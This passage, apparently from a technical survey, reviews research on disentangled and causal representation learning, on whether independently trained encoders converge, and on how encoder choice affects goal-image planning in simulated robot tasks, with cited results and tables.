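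Another score, *DCI disentanglement*, measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. An encoder that outputs the cube's position twice and the lamp's brightness once would get a perfect score. Its MIG would be only 0.5, because two coordinates are equally informative about the cube's position.

Locatello and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of an object in a room. The models seemed about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one latent at a time and looked at the decoded pictures. The first model had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the second had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94. The two scores therefore ranked the models in opposite orders, even though they were among the scores that agreed best across the whole study.

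### Methods, strengths and luck

In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in models' scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. For the MIG, method and strength explained 89 percent of the variance on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, but only 29 percent on white shapes against a noisy background. Models with a poor strength setting often scored higher than models with a good one because of a lucky random start.

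Luck would matter less if developers could recognise the good runs, but measures that require no labels, such as the error in the rebuilt images, did not reliably identify them. Locatello and colleagues then used labels on one data set to choose a method and strength, and applied the same choice elsewhere. They compared this choice with randomly selected models 10,000 times and counted how often it did at least as well.

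| Score used for the comparison | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so even a useless rule would succeed slightly more than half the time. The highest success rate, 81.9 percent, requires labels for the same data set, and anyone who has those could use them in training. With labels from a different data set, the advantage was small, and it nearly disappeared when the score also changed.

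Duan and colleagues later proposed selecting settings that give stable results across runs. This requires no labels, but results can be stable without matching the true factors.

The study's comparison of methods is now mainly of historical interest. Locatello and colleagues used a single network design with ten latents, and in all their data sets the factors were few, independent and evenly distributed. The results still show that, even under these favourable conditions, good separation depended on settings and random starts that nobody could reliably choose from the images.

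### A lost shape and a test of usefulness

In one of the data sets, the program draws each shape on a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The models' rebuilt images no longer showed the object's shape, probably because the training objective rewards accurate pixels and the background fills most of the picture. The benchmark lists the shape as a factor and treats the background as noise, but the objective does not make that distinction. Locatello and colleagues did not test this explanation. When they used random noise as the background instead, the models left out the noise and still produced reasonable images, presumably because ten latents cannot describe noise that differs at every pixel.

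The loss of shape is a different problem from those shown by the results on scores, which are mostly about axes. The encoder discarded information that the experimenters cared about and that nobody had declared a nuisance.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled encodings let a later program learn from fewer labelled examples, which is one practical reason for wanting them. They trained classifiers to predict each factor from the encodings, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. For each model, they divided the accuracy with 100 images by the accuracy with 10,000, so a high ratio means the classifier did nearly as well with 100 images as with 10,000. Models with better disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The pictures of an object in a room were a partial exception, but only with one of the two kinds of classifier.

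On some data sets, better disentanglement scores did go with higher accuracy. This may be because the scores partly measure how much information an encoding contains, whether or not the factors are separate. Locatello and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the negative result, because few of their models were well disentangled and a classifier that predicts factors can combine several coordinates. They cite other studies that found benefits for fairness and for visual reasoning puzzles, where the arrangement of the information matters more.

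### Why some runs succeed

Some models did separate the factors well, even though the ideal objective scores an encoding and a rotated copy of it equally. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this separation to the shape of the clouds. The encoder outputs one width per latent, so a cloud can be longer in one direction than another, but its long and short directions must line up with the latent axes. Developers probably adopted this restriction to simplify the computation, but it also gives some rotations a lower loss than others.

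Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two latents, $x$ and $y$, and a decoder that produces three pixel values:

$$4x+y,\qquad -3x+y,\qquad 5x-y.$$

Let $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ be the variances of the cloud in the two directions. Random variation in $x$ adds $50\sigma_x^2$ to the squared error of the rebuilt image on average, since $4^2+3^2+5^2=50$, and variation in $y$ adds $3\sigma_y^2$. The penalty on narrow clouds roughly fixes the product of the variances, which we can set to 1. The smallest possible error is then

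$$50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2 = 2\sqrt{50\cdot 3}\approx 24.5.$$

To reach it, the encoder describes $x$ precisely, because errors in $x$ are expensive, and leaves $y$ about 17 times as much variance.

If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder is adjusted to match, the centres of the clouds still produce the same images, but the coefficients change from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5. Both latents now strongly affect the image, so the encoder can no longer use low precision for one of them. The smallest error rises to 52.4, so training favours the unrotated version.

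More generally, the error is smallest when the latents move the image in perpendicular directions. Theorists later used this orthogonality condition to prove that images can determine their factors, but here it is a side effect of the clouds' shape. It resembles *principal component analysis*, or PCA, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If two perpendicular directions have equally strong effects, rotating them doesn't change the calculated error. A β-VAE trained on the table would therefore tend to separate the cube from the lamp if they moved the image in perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

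Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the clouds tilt in any direction. On the white shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder without clouds. The restriction on the clouds is an inductive bias with a large effect, although nobody introduced it because of a belief about which factors matter.

### Small changes that remove the advantage

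A bias towards principal components helps only if those components line up with the factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) changed the benchmark pictures so that the components no longer lined up with the factors (*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*).

They first trained several β-VAEs from different random starts and selected the most disentangled and the most entangled. Next, they trained another network to add a faint pattern to every picture. The pattern made the pictures easier to rebuild from the entangled encoding and harder from the disentangled one. It depended only on the picture's factors, so the factors stayed the same. For the pictures of an object in a room, no pixel changed by more than 17.5 percent of its range. Finally, they trained new models on the altered pictures. The table gives the average MIG over ten runs.

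| Method | Original pictures | Designed pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation contrastive learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are two of the methods that penalise dependence between latents. All four autoencoders scored much worse with the designed pattern. Random noise with the same limit did not cause such a drop, so the size of the changes cannot explain it. Retuning the strength settings restored the scores only at strengths where the models had begun to leave out factors altogether.

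Permutation contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed in 2017, uses the order of video frames and has no clouds or decoder. Its score hardly changed, which is evidence that the factors were still recoverable. SlowVAE also uses the order of frames and has a proof of identifiability, but its score fell by three-quarters. Zietlow and colleagues infer that it had succeeded because of the same alignment as the others. So even when a method has been proven able to recover the factors, its good score may come from something other than the mechanism in the proof.

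The results for white shapes are less clear. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the designed pattern, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. FactorVAE's score fell more with the noise than with the pattern. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides the less visible factors in these simple pictures, such as orientation. They leave open whether the helpful alignment is common in real photographs.

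### Factors that vary together

The benchmarks also contain every combination of factors equally often, which is rare in other data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses foot length and body height as an example. Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can easily imagine either changing without the other.

Most of the autoencoders assume independent latents, and Träuble and colleagues prove that this assumption favours entangled models when the factors are correlated. Suppose somebody tends to turn up the lamp when the cube is at the far end of the groove. A model with independent latents for the cube and the lamp would produce dark pictures of the cube at the far end as often as bright ones. Few of the training photographs with the cube there are dark, so only a model with entangled latents can match their distribution.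 The 2019 theorem shows that an entangled model can fit the images as well as the disentangled one. With correlated factors and independent latents, the entangled model fits them better, and more photographs would only make this clearer.

In a study of 4,260 models, Träuble and colleagues made pairs of factors rise and fall together in the training pictures. One pair was an object's size and the viewing angle. A measure of how hard it is to separate these two factors was 0.08 when they were independent, 0.13 with the weakest correlation and 0.38 with the strongest. Typically, one latent followed the common change in both factors and another followed departures from it, much like the sum and difference of position and brightness. The effect was smaller on two other data sets, where the measure rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

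The models still retained the information. One could rebuild pictures with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. Träuble and colleagues found that a linear correction based on 100 labelled pictures reduced the measure from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of pictures that differ in one factor worked better and often gave a perfect DCI score, which is consistent with the theorems about such pairs. Both remedies need more than the pictures themselves, since someone has to supply the labels or arrange the pairs.

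### A tunnel with a lamp and two filters

All but a few of these tests use drawings. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from real optical equipment whose inputs they control. At one end of a closed tunnel is a light source with adjustable red, green and blue brightness. The light passes through two rotating polarising filters and reaches a camera. Two filters together let through an amount of light that depends on the angle between them, roughly in proportion to

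$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)+\beta_0,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the filters' positions and $\beta_0$ is a small constant for light that always leaks through. The true factors are the three brightness settings and the two positions.

The formula contains only the difference between the filters' positions, but reflections from their frames form a halo around the edge of the image that reveals each position separately. A network trained with labels recovered all five factors from new images, so the images do contain them. If they did not, a failure to recover the factors would prove little. Gamella and colleagues later revised the paper, partly to make this point clearer, after discussions with Locatello and colleagues.

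One study tested three methods of causal representation learning, each proven to recover factors under certain conditions. It varied the inputs as each proof requires, so only the way the images formed was outside its control. It also built a simulator that produces realistic but noise-free images from the same inputs.

The first method, by Buchholz and colleagues, uses 10,000 images taken without interventions and, for each of the five factors, 10,000 taken while the experimenters intervened on that factor. On simulated images, its learned latents had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true factors. On real images the correlation was 0.285, and five runs produced very different graphs of which factors influence which. The method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly, but the real light source flickers and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the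 method is highly sensitive to such noise.

The second method, by Yao and colleagues, takes several simultaneous measurements of one scene and extracts the factors they share. When Gamella and colleagues paired images with readings from light sensors, the method recovered the three brightness settings. It succeeded even though the proof assumes that different settings cannot give similar readings, and here they can. They then paired the images with sensors that report each filter's position almost exactly. This should have been easier, but the image encoder failed to find the positions. An identical network had found them when trained with labels. The results were about equally poor on simulated images.

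The third method, CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues, uses image sequences and a record of which factor someone intervened on at each step. A well-separated encoding would have an $R^2$ near 1 between each factor and the latents meant for it. CITRIS averaged 0.092 on real images and 0.120 on simulated ones. Latents meant for other factors sometimes had a much higher $R^2$, up to 0.620 on real images and 0.636 on simulated ones. The original CITRIS experiments used the true factors to help select the best model during training. Gamella and colleagues left out that step because a user with a real system would not know the factors.

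### What a failure or a success shows

A method can fail because one of its assumptions is false or because training does not find the solution that the theorem describes. The first method succeeded on simulated images, so it probably failed on real ones because of a false assumption about how images form. The other two failed on both kinds of image, so the comparison does not show which cause was responsible. Gamella and colleagues checked their software against the original experiments, tried many settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have helped.

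None of these failures contradicts a theorem, but they are discouraging for anyone who wants to use the methods. The tunnel has five factors and simple physics, and its conditions are far better controlled than those in a room with people in it, so a method that fails there will probably fail in harder settings too.

Success on the tunnel would be weaker evidence than failure, because a method that works there might still fail on another system. In Gamella and colleagues' words, "only a negative result is truly informative". Success on simulated data is weaker still when developers generate the data to satisfy their own assumptions, as they commonly do.

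Benchmarks not built for a particular method reduce this problem. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers simulated scenes that look much more realistic than the early drawings and keeps a full record of the factors. Researchers still depend on simulation. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses CausalVerse's 200,000 images and 3 million video frames because the true factors of real images are hard to obtain.

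Even with better images, an encoder can score highly without recovering the true factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out that every score depends on assumptions about how the factors are distributed, how many coordinates the encoder has, how many samples are available and which ambiguities are acceptable. For example, if an encoder has hundreds of coordinates and is tested on a few dozen images, some coordinate will usually correlate with a given factor by chance.

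### Recovering a group of factors

Another response is to seek a weaker guarantee. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that the usual assumptions about interventions may each be reasonable but rarely all hold at once. Typical guarantees require, among other things, that each intervention changes exactly one factor, samples are independent and the number of factors is known. A robot's movements usually change several factors at the same time, and consecutive video frames are not independent.

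Acartürk and colleagues therefore aim to recover only the group of factors that the interventions affect directly, without separating the factors inside it. They prove that this is possible if no factor outside the group influences one inside it and if the interventions are varied enough to cover every direction within the group. Nobody has to record which factors each intervention changed. In a test on video of a simulated robot, the encoding still retained substantial information about the group, although several of the proof's assumptions did not hold.

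They call all the remaining factors *nuisance* coordinates. A factor is a nuisance if no intervention acts on it directly, regardless of what the encoding is meant to be used for. If an arm pushed the cube in many ways but never touched the dimmer, the cube's position would belong to the block and the lamp's brightness would be a nuisance, even if the operator wanted the arm to learn to adjust the light.

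## Whether independently trained encoders converge on the same representation

Researchers can't score an encoder of ordinary photographs against the true factors behind them, because nobody has a list of those factors. But they can compare encoders with one another. If teams using different data and training methods keep arriving at nearly the same encoding, then perhaps the world does determine a representation, and less depends on the choice of encoder than the theorems imply.

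### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. A photograph and its caption are likewise partial records of the same scene, so a good vision model and a good language model should arrange scenes in the same way.

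Two encoders may have different numbers of outputs, so Huh and colleagues did not compare coordinates. They compared which items each encoder places close together. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items whose encodings are nearest to that of item $i$ under encoder $A$, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for encoder $B$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score for $n$ items is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

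Two encoders can be compared by the fraction of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that they share, averaged over a set of $n$ items. This average is 1 if the encoders always give the same neighbours, and about $k/n$ if they are unrelated. To compare a vision model with a language model, one checks whether a picture's neighbours are the same items as its caption's neighbours.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had encodings more similar to one another. Better language models also matched vision models more closely on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, but the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

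They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every sensor records each event without loss or noise. Suppose training teaches an encoder to distinguish observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under ideal training, the inner product of two encodings equals, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur within a chosen time window. A lossless sensor only renames events, so $K$ is the same for cameras and for text. Inner products determine a set of vectors up to rotation and reflection, which means that all such encoders would also give the same goal distances.

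Those distances would depend on how things happened to move. The slow cube and the flickering lamp had correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between neighbouring frames. The proof does not cover continuous Gaussian factors like these, but if we extend $K$ to them, the squared distance it implies gives a factor with correlation $\rho$ the weight $\rho/(1-\rho^2)$, in units of its standard deviation. The cube's weight is then 4.7 and the lamp's is 0.67, a ratio of 7.1. If the pairs are two frames apart and the correlations have fallen to 0.81 and 0.25, the ratio is 8.8. All the encoders would converge, but on weights that depend on how fast the cube moved, how much the lamp flickered and which window the designer chose.

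### Larger samples and stricter measures

The original comparison of pictures and captions used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so each neighbourhood covered about one percent of the collection. In such a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pairs, using the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama.

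| Collection | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption names the same model of car in any pose. The scores are still far above chance, but identical representations would match at every level of detail. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to always cover one percent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but order the items inside them differently. Longer captions raised the agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but not beyond that.

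Agreement stayed much higher between models trained on the same kind of data. As the collection grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLlama gave the same nearest neighbour 59 to 62 percent of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35 to 45 percent of the time.

Some of the apparent convergence also came from the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that unrelated encodings with $d_x$ and $d_y$ standardised outputs do not have zero covariance in a finite sample. The expected sum of their squared covariances is

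$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

which grows with the width of the models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models offer more chances for a lucky one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, measured how high the best score rose by chance, and rescaled the real scores accordingly.

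Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' complete tables of inner products. The correction lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse comparison.

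*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that these measures mix: whether a comparison is local or global, and whether it involves distances. For a global comparison without distances, its method links all the items by the shortest possible network of connections and counts how many links two encodings share. More capable models generally shared more links, as well as more neighbours. The method then multiplies each shared link or neighbour by

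$$\left(\frac{\text{smaller distance}}{\text{larger distance}}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

after putting both sets of distances on a common scale. The agreement weakened as $\tau$ fell, and the advantage of more capable models faded. The stricter settings are very strict, however. A ten percent mismatch keeps 91 percent of the credit when $\tau$ is 1, but less than a hundredth of one percent when $\tau$ is 0.01. Low scores at that setting are weak evidence of a disagreement that would matter in practice.

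### What shared neighbours say about a goal

A planner only needs to compare which of two states is closer to the goal, so it doesn't need two encoders to give the same distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a result that connects these comparisons to the neighbour score. If there are no ties, two encodings agree on every such comparison exactly when they share the same $k$ nearest neighbours for every $k$. This is because the nearest item, the nearest two, the nearest three and so on together determine the whole ranking.

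Perfect neighbour agreement at every $k$ would therefore settle the weights, at least for goal photographs and states like those tested. Partial agreement leaves a lot of room. Suppose two encoders both recover the cube's position and the lamp's brightness without error, but one counts a centimetre as 20 lux and the other as 100. If photographs are spread evenly around the goal, the nearest ones under each encoder fill an ellipse. The two ellipses have the same area, but the second is narrower in position and wider in brightness. When the exchange rates differ by a factor $r$, the share of neighbours in common is

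$$\frac4\pi\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt r},$$

which is 0.54 for $r=5$. This share stays the same as the collection grows, as long as the neighbourhood holds many photographs but covers only a small part of the scene's range. Two encoders can thus have a high and stable score, contain identical information, and still rank the misplaced cube and the wrong lighting in opposite orders.

In Koepke and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, pairs of vision models shared 48 to 68 percent of each picture's ten nearest neighbours when there was one picture per category. With twenty pictures per category, they shared 73 to 82 percent, because the neighbourhoods filled up with pictures from the same category. Encoders match well on what kind of thing a picture shows, but less well on finer distinctions.

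A robot's planner depends on those finer distinctions, since all its candidate states show the same table. The large tests use varied collections of pictures rather than thousands of views of one scene, so they provide little direct evidence about how two encoders would weigh differences in the cube against differences in the lamp. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence among models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

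### Agreement across runs and agreement with the truth

Encoders can learn the same representation without recovering the true factors. Träuble and colleagues' models typically mixed size and viewing angle when the two varied together. If every run mixed them in the same way, the encoders would all learn the same wrong axes.

Nelson and colleagues proved separate theorems for agreement across runs (statistical identifiability) and agreement with the true factors (structural identifiability). For agreement across runs, suppose that every ideal training run produces the same final output, such as the same reconstructed image. Suppose also that the decoder, locally, stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of $1+L$. Then the encodings from any two runs match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within

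$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on $L$. If the decoder preserves distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the mismatch. The theorem assumes almost nothing about how the images formed.

If there were no mismatch, two such encoders would give the same ranking for every goal photograph. But a decoder that preserves distances makes small changes in the encoding proportional to changes in the pixels. The encoders would therefore agree on weights set by the pixels, and those weights make the lamp count heavily.

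Nelson and colleagues apply linear ICA to the encoding to recover the true factors approximately, much as Horan and colleagues did. The process that forms the images must also approximately preserve distances, and they assume perfect reconstruction and independent, non-Gaussian factors.

In practice, neither kind of agreement was complete. Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained separately on the same data. The best linear map from one encoding to the other left an average mismatch of 17.5 percent of the encoding's diameter. The best rotation left 20.6 percent, and ICA, which is not given matched pairs, left 31.2 percent.

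One test of whether encodings match the true factors applied ICA to the encodings of ordinary autoencoders trained on four benchmark data sets. ICA raised the average score for how closely each coordinate follows a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. Nearly all of the gain came from computer-generated pictures. On photographs of a real robot arm, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. These scores show what is possible, but labels helped select the best models, so a user without labels should not expect to match them.

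### Encoders that match after a linear map

*Social-JEPA* tests a weaker kind of agreement. It trains pairs of predictive encoders separately on different views of the same things, such as toys photographed from angles 160 degrees apart, then fits a single matrix $W$ to predict one encoder's output from the other's. The matrix explains 89 percent of the variance on new pictures of the toys and 85 percent for the front and rear cameras of a car.

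The paper gives 0.873 for ImageNet in one table and 0.489 in another without explaining the difference. When the developers shuffled the pixels, which destroyed the objects in the pictures, a linear map still explained 62 percent of the variance. The rank correlation between the two encoders' distances fell much further, from 0.87 to 0.28. A good linear fit alone therefore doesn't show that two encoders represent the same structure in a scene.

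To the extent that a linear map between the two encoders fits, engineers can use it to convert a linear readout of the cube's position from one encoder to the other. But the map can change which state is closer to a goal. For the toys, $W$ stretched one direction 1.68 times as much as another, even though the developers had first rescaled every coordinate to a variance of one. If those two directions were the cube and the lamp, one encoder might treat a centimetre of error as equal to 30 lux and the other as equal to 50, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the misplaced cube and the wrong lighting.

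### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell studied the question theoretically in their 2025 paper on *natural latents*. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about what they can observe but may use different latent variables, and ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

Divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

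1. **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, the two parts are independent.
2. **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

Suppose the first agent's latent $\Lambda$ is redundant, meaning one can compute it from either part, $X_1$ or $X_2$. Suppose also that the second agent's latent $\Lambda'$ mediates between the parts, meaning that once $\Lambda'$ is known, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. If $\Lambda$ could still vary once $\Lambda'$ was known, learning $X_1$ would reveal the value of $\Lambda$ and therefore something about $X_2$, which contradicts mediation. So $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$. If both latents are natural, meaning each is redundant and mediates between the parts, the same argument works in both directions, so each determines the other.

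The argument tolerates small violations. If $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty and $I$ the remaining dependence, then

$$H(\Lambda\mid\Lambda') \le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda') + H(\Lambda\mid X_1) + H(\Lambda\mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further constraints, no more general conditions guarantee such a translation.

What the theorem guarantees depends on how we divide the observations. If we divide the photograph of the table into the strip around the groove and everything else, and ignore shadows that fall outside the strip, each part reveals the lamp's brightness, and the parts are independent once the brightness is known. Brightness is therefore a natural latent, and any model that accounts for the dependence between the parts must contain it. The cube's position is not a natural latent, because only the strip shows it. If we instead add a second camera and treat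 the two cameras' pictures as the parts, each picture reveals both position and brightness, so position and brightness together are a natural latent.

The guarantee also covers only what information a latent contains. Any invertible recoding of a natural latent is natural too, including the scrambled coordinates of the 2019 proof and a version that multiplies brightness by a thousand. The theorem therefore does not determine the representation's axes or how much weight each one gets. It also does not apply to an encoder that training has made invariant to the lamp, because that encoder no longer accounts for the dependence between the parts.

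### Where the agreement comes from

Encoders may match because the world has a certain structure, or because their developers made similar choices. Many developers train on overlapping data from the internet and copy one another's augmentations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem predicts that two encoders trained with the same colour changes will both discard hue. They would then match because of those shared colour changes, and comparing them could not show that different augmentations would have preserved hue.

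Network design can produce similarity even before training. In language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA score of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that network width inflates CKA, so the exact numbers may be misleading. Still, the comparison shows that a high similarity score need not come from anything the models learned.

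*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to. Agreement between vision and language models is the best evidence that the convergence comes from the world itself, because these models share neither pixels nor image augmentations. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and mention what interests them. A caption for a picture of the table would probably mention the cube but not the lamp's setting.

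Huh and colleagues' explanation also leaves a role for human purposes. They argue that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. They add that large networks are better at finding the best solution and tend to favour simple ones. But people choose the tasks, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like abilities and that systems built for a special purpose might not converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers the more modest reading that models may converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. People also influence those observations by choosing where to point their cameras.

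An experiment could separate these explanations by training encoders with deliberately different data, augmentations and designs, then comparing how they rank small changes to a single scene. If the rankings still matched, a shared training recipe would be an unlikely explanation for how much weight the encoders give each change. Every encoder might still give the lamp more weight than the operator does.

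## Planners given a goal image under different encoders

In a simulator, an experimenter can repeat a scene exactly, give the planner the same goal photograph, and change only the encoder or the lighting. The planner still prefers the movements whose predicted final encoding is closest to the photograph's, so any difference in what the arm does comes from the encoding or from the predictor trained on it. Small simulated tasks can show that the encoder affects the outcome, but not how often this matters for robots in use.

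*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares video encoders on simulated arm tasks, using the same predictor design for each. On clean images, the arm succeeded in nearly every attempt with two versions of V-JEPA, but failed most of the time with VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2, which use other training methods. When the experimenters corrupted the images or covered parts of them, the arm completed 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and one with VideoMAEv2. These failures don't show what counted as part of the goal under each encoder, because the goal distance may have favoured the wrong states or the predictor may have failed to predict how the encoding would change.

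Encoders differ less when the choice is easy. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), five encoders all ranked an expert's movements above random ones almost perfectly. Their results differed more when the alternatives were altered copies of the expert's movements. V-JEPA 2.1 stayed among the best two in these tests, but the order of the other encoders changed from test to test. This fits the earlier finding that encoders agree more on broad categories than on fine distinctions.

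### A cube 10 centimetres from its target

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) traced individual failures to particular decisions. They studied LeWorldModel on a simulated task in which an arm must bring a cube to within 4 centimetres of its target. For each failure, they restored the simulator to the moment of planning and tried something else.

In one case, the arm carried out a plan that left the cube 10.00 centimetres from the target, although the planner had evaluated a sequence during the same search that would have left it 1.49 centimetres away. Zeng and colleagues carried out both sequences from the same starting state and encoded the resulting images. The squared distance to the goal's encoding was 207.37 for the failure and 345.24 for the success. These distances did not depend on the predictor, so the encoder itself placed the worse outcome closer to the goal. The ranking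 of the misplaced cube and the wrong lighting was reversed in the same way, but only in a calculation.

The encoder might have given more weight to the arm than to the cube. Zeng and colleagues also compared the full physical states, with each variable rescaled by its usual spread, and found the successful outcome nearer on that measure too (0.473 against 2.026). Heavy weighting of one small discrepancy, such as the gripper's angle, could still explain the encoder's ranking.

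In another case, a faint checkerboard pattern covered both the current image and the goal image, and the arm failed within its 50 steps. When Zeng and colleagues removed the pattern from both images for only the first planning call, the arm succeeded at step 21 from the same starting state. Both images had the same pattern, so the goal, unlike a photograph taken under a brighter lamp, didn't require any change in appearance. The pattern must have disturbed how the encoder represented the arm and the cube, or how the predictor used that representation.

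The predictor was at fault in a third case. When Zeng and colleagues encoded the real outcomes, the better one had the lower cost, 81.32 against 227.16. Before the movements, however, the predictor had given the failed plan the lower cost, 2.87 against 55.00 for the successful one. Zeng and colleagues caution that such replays show where an inconsistency occurs but not what causes it. They also chose all three cases from failed attempts, so the cases don't show how common each problem is.

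### Three error rates

To measure frequency, Zeng and colleagues counted three kinds of error across many images:

- **Appearance.** The encoder correctly places one image nearer than another to a third, but the order reverses when all three get the same change of brightness, tint or pattern.
- **Physical difference.** The encoder places a state from the most distant quarter at least as near as one from the nearest quarter.
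- **Consequences of actions.** The encoder correctly shows that one pair of actions leads to more different results than another pair, but the predictor does not.

The designers then trained a new version, PhyLatent, with five additional objectives. One makes the encoder give similar outputs when the brightness or colour of an image shifts. Another uses the simulator's record of positions, angles and speeds, and requires that a small network can read these values from the encoding. The other three concern predictions. The designers therefore specified some changes the encoder should ignore and some variables it should keep.

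| Error rate on the cube task | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 19.58% | 10.99% |
| Physical difference | 45.51% | 32.82% |
| Consequences of actions | 14.47% | 7.65% |

LeWorldModel did only slightly better than chance on the second test, where random guessing would give 50 percent. Some of its errors may reflect disagreement about how to weight the cube, the arm and the gripper, which the test has to combine into one physical distance. But in a task where a dot moves between two rooms, the physical distance depends only on the dot's position, and the error rate was still 47.68 percent. The test also rescales every encoding to the same length, which the planner does not do, so it only approximates the planner's goal distance.

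Planning success on the cube task rose from 69.67 to 81.67 percent. Adding only the objective that uses the simulator's record raised it to 80.67 percent, so the list of variables accounts for most of the gain on this task. Average success over four tasks rose from 79.92 to 86.54 percent. Sub-JEPA, which loosens LeWorldModel's requirement of equal spread and uses no list of variables, averaged 86.33 percent.

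The cube figures can overstate how well a planner works, because the cube often starts close to its target. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found that an arm that does nothing succeeds 56 percent of the time on this benchmark when goals are 25 steps away. Better evidence of an improvement comes from the quarter of PhyLatent's test cases where the cube had farthest to go, in which success rose from 26.67 to 60.00 percent.

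### Backgrounds that the training did not cover

Zeng and colleagues also tested both versions with a colour gradient or a wavy texture added to the current and goal images. The table gives success rates in percent, first for LeWorldModel and then for PhyLatent.

| Task | Unaltered images | Gradient | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 72.7 → 78.7 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 58.0 → 78.0 |
| Crossing two rooms | 85.3 → 95.3 | 47.3 → 22.7 | 77.3 → 44.7 |
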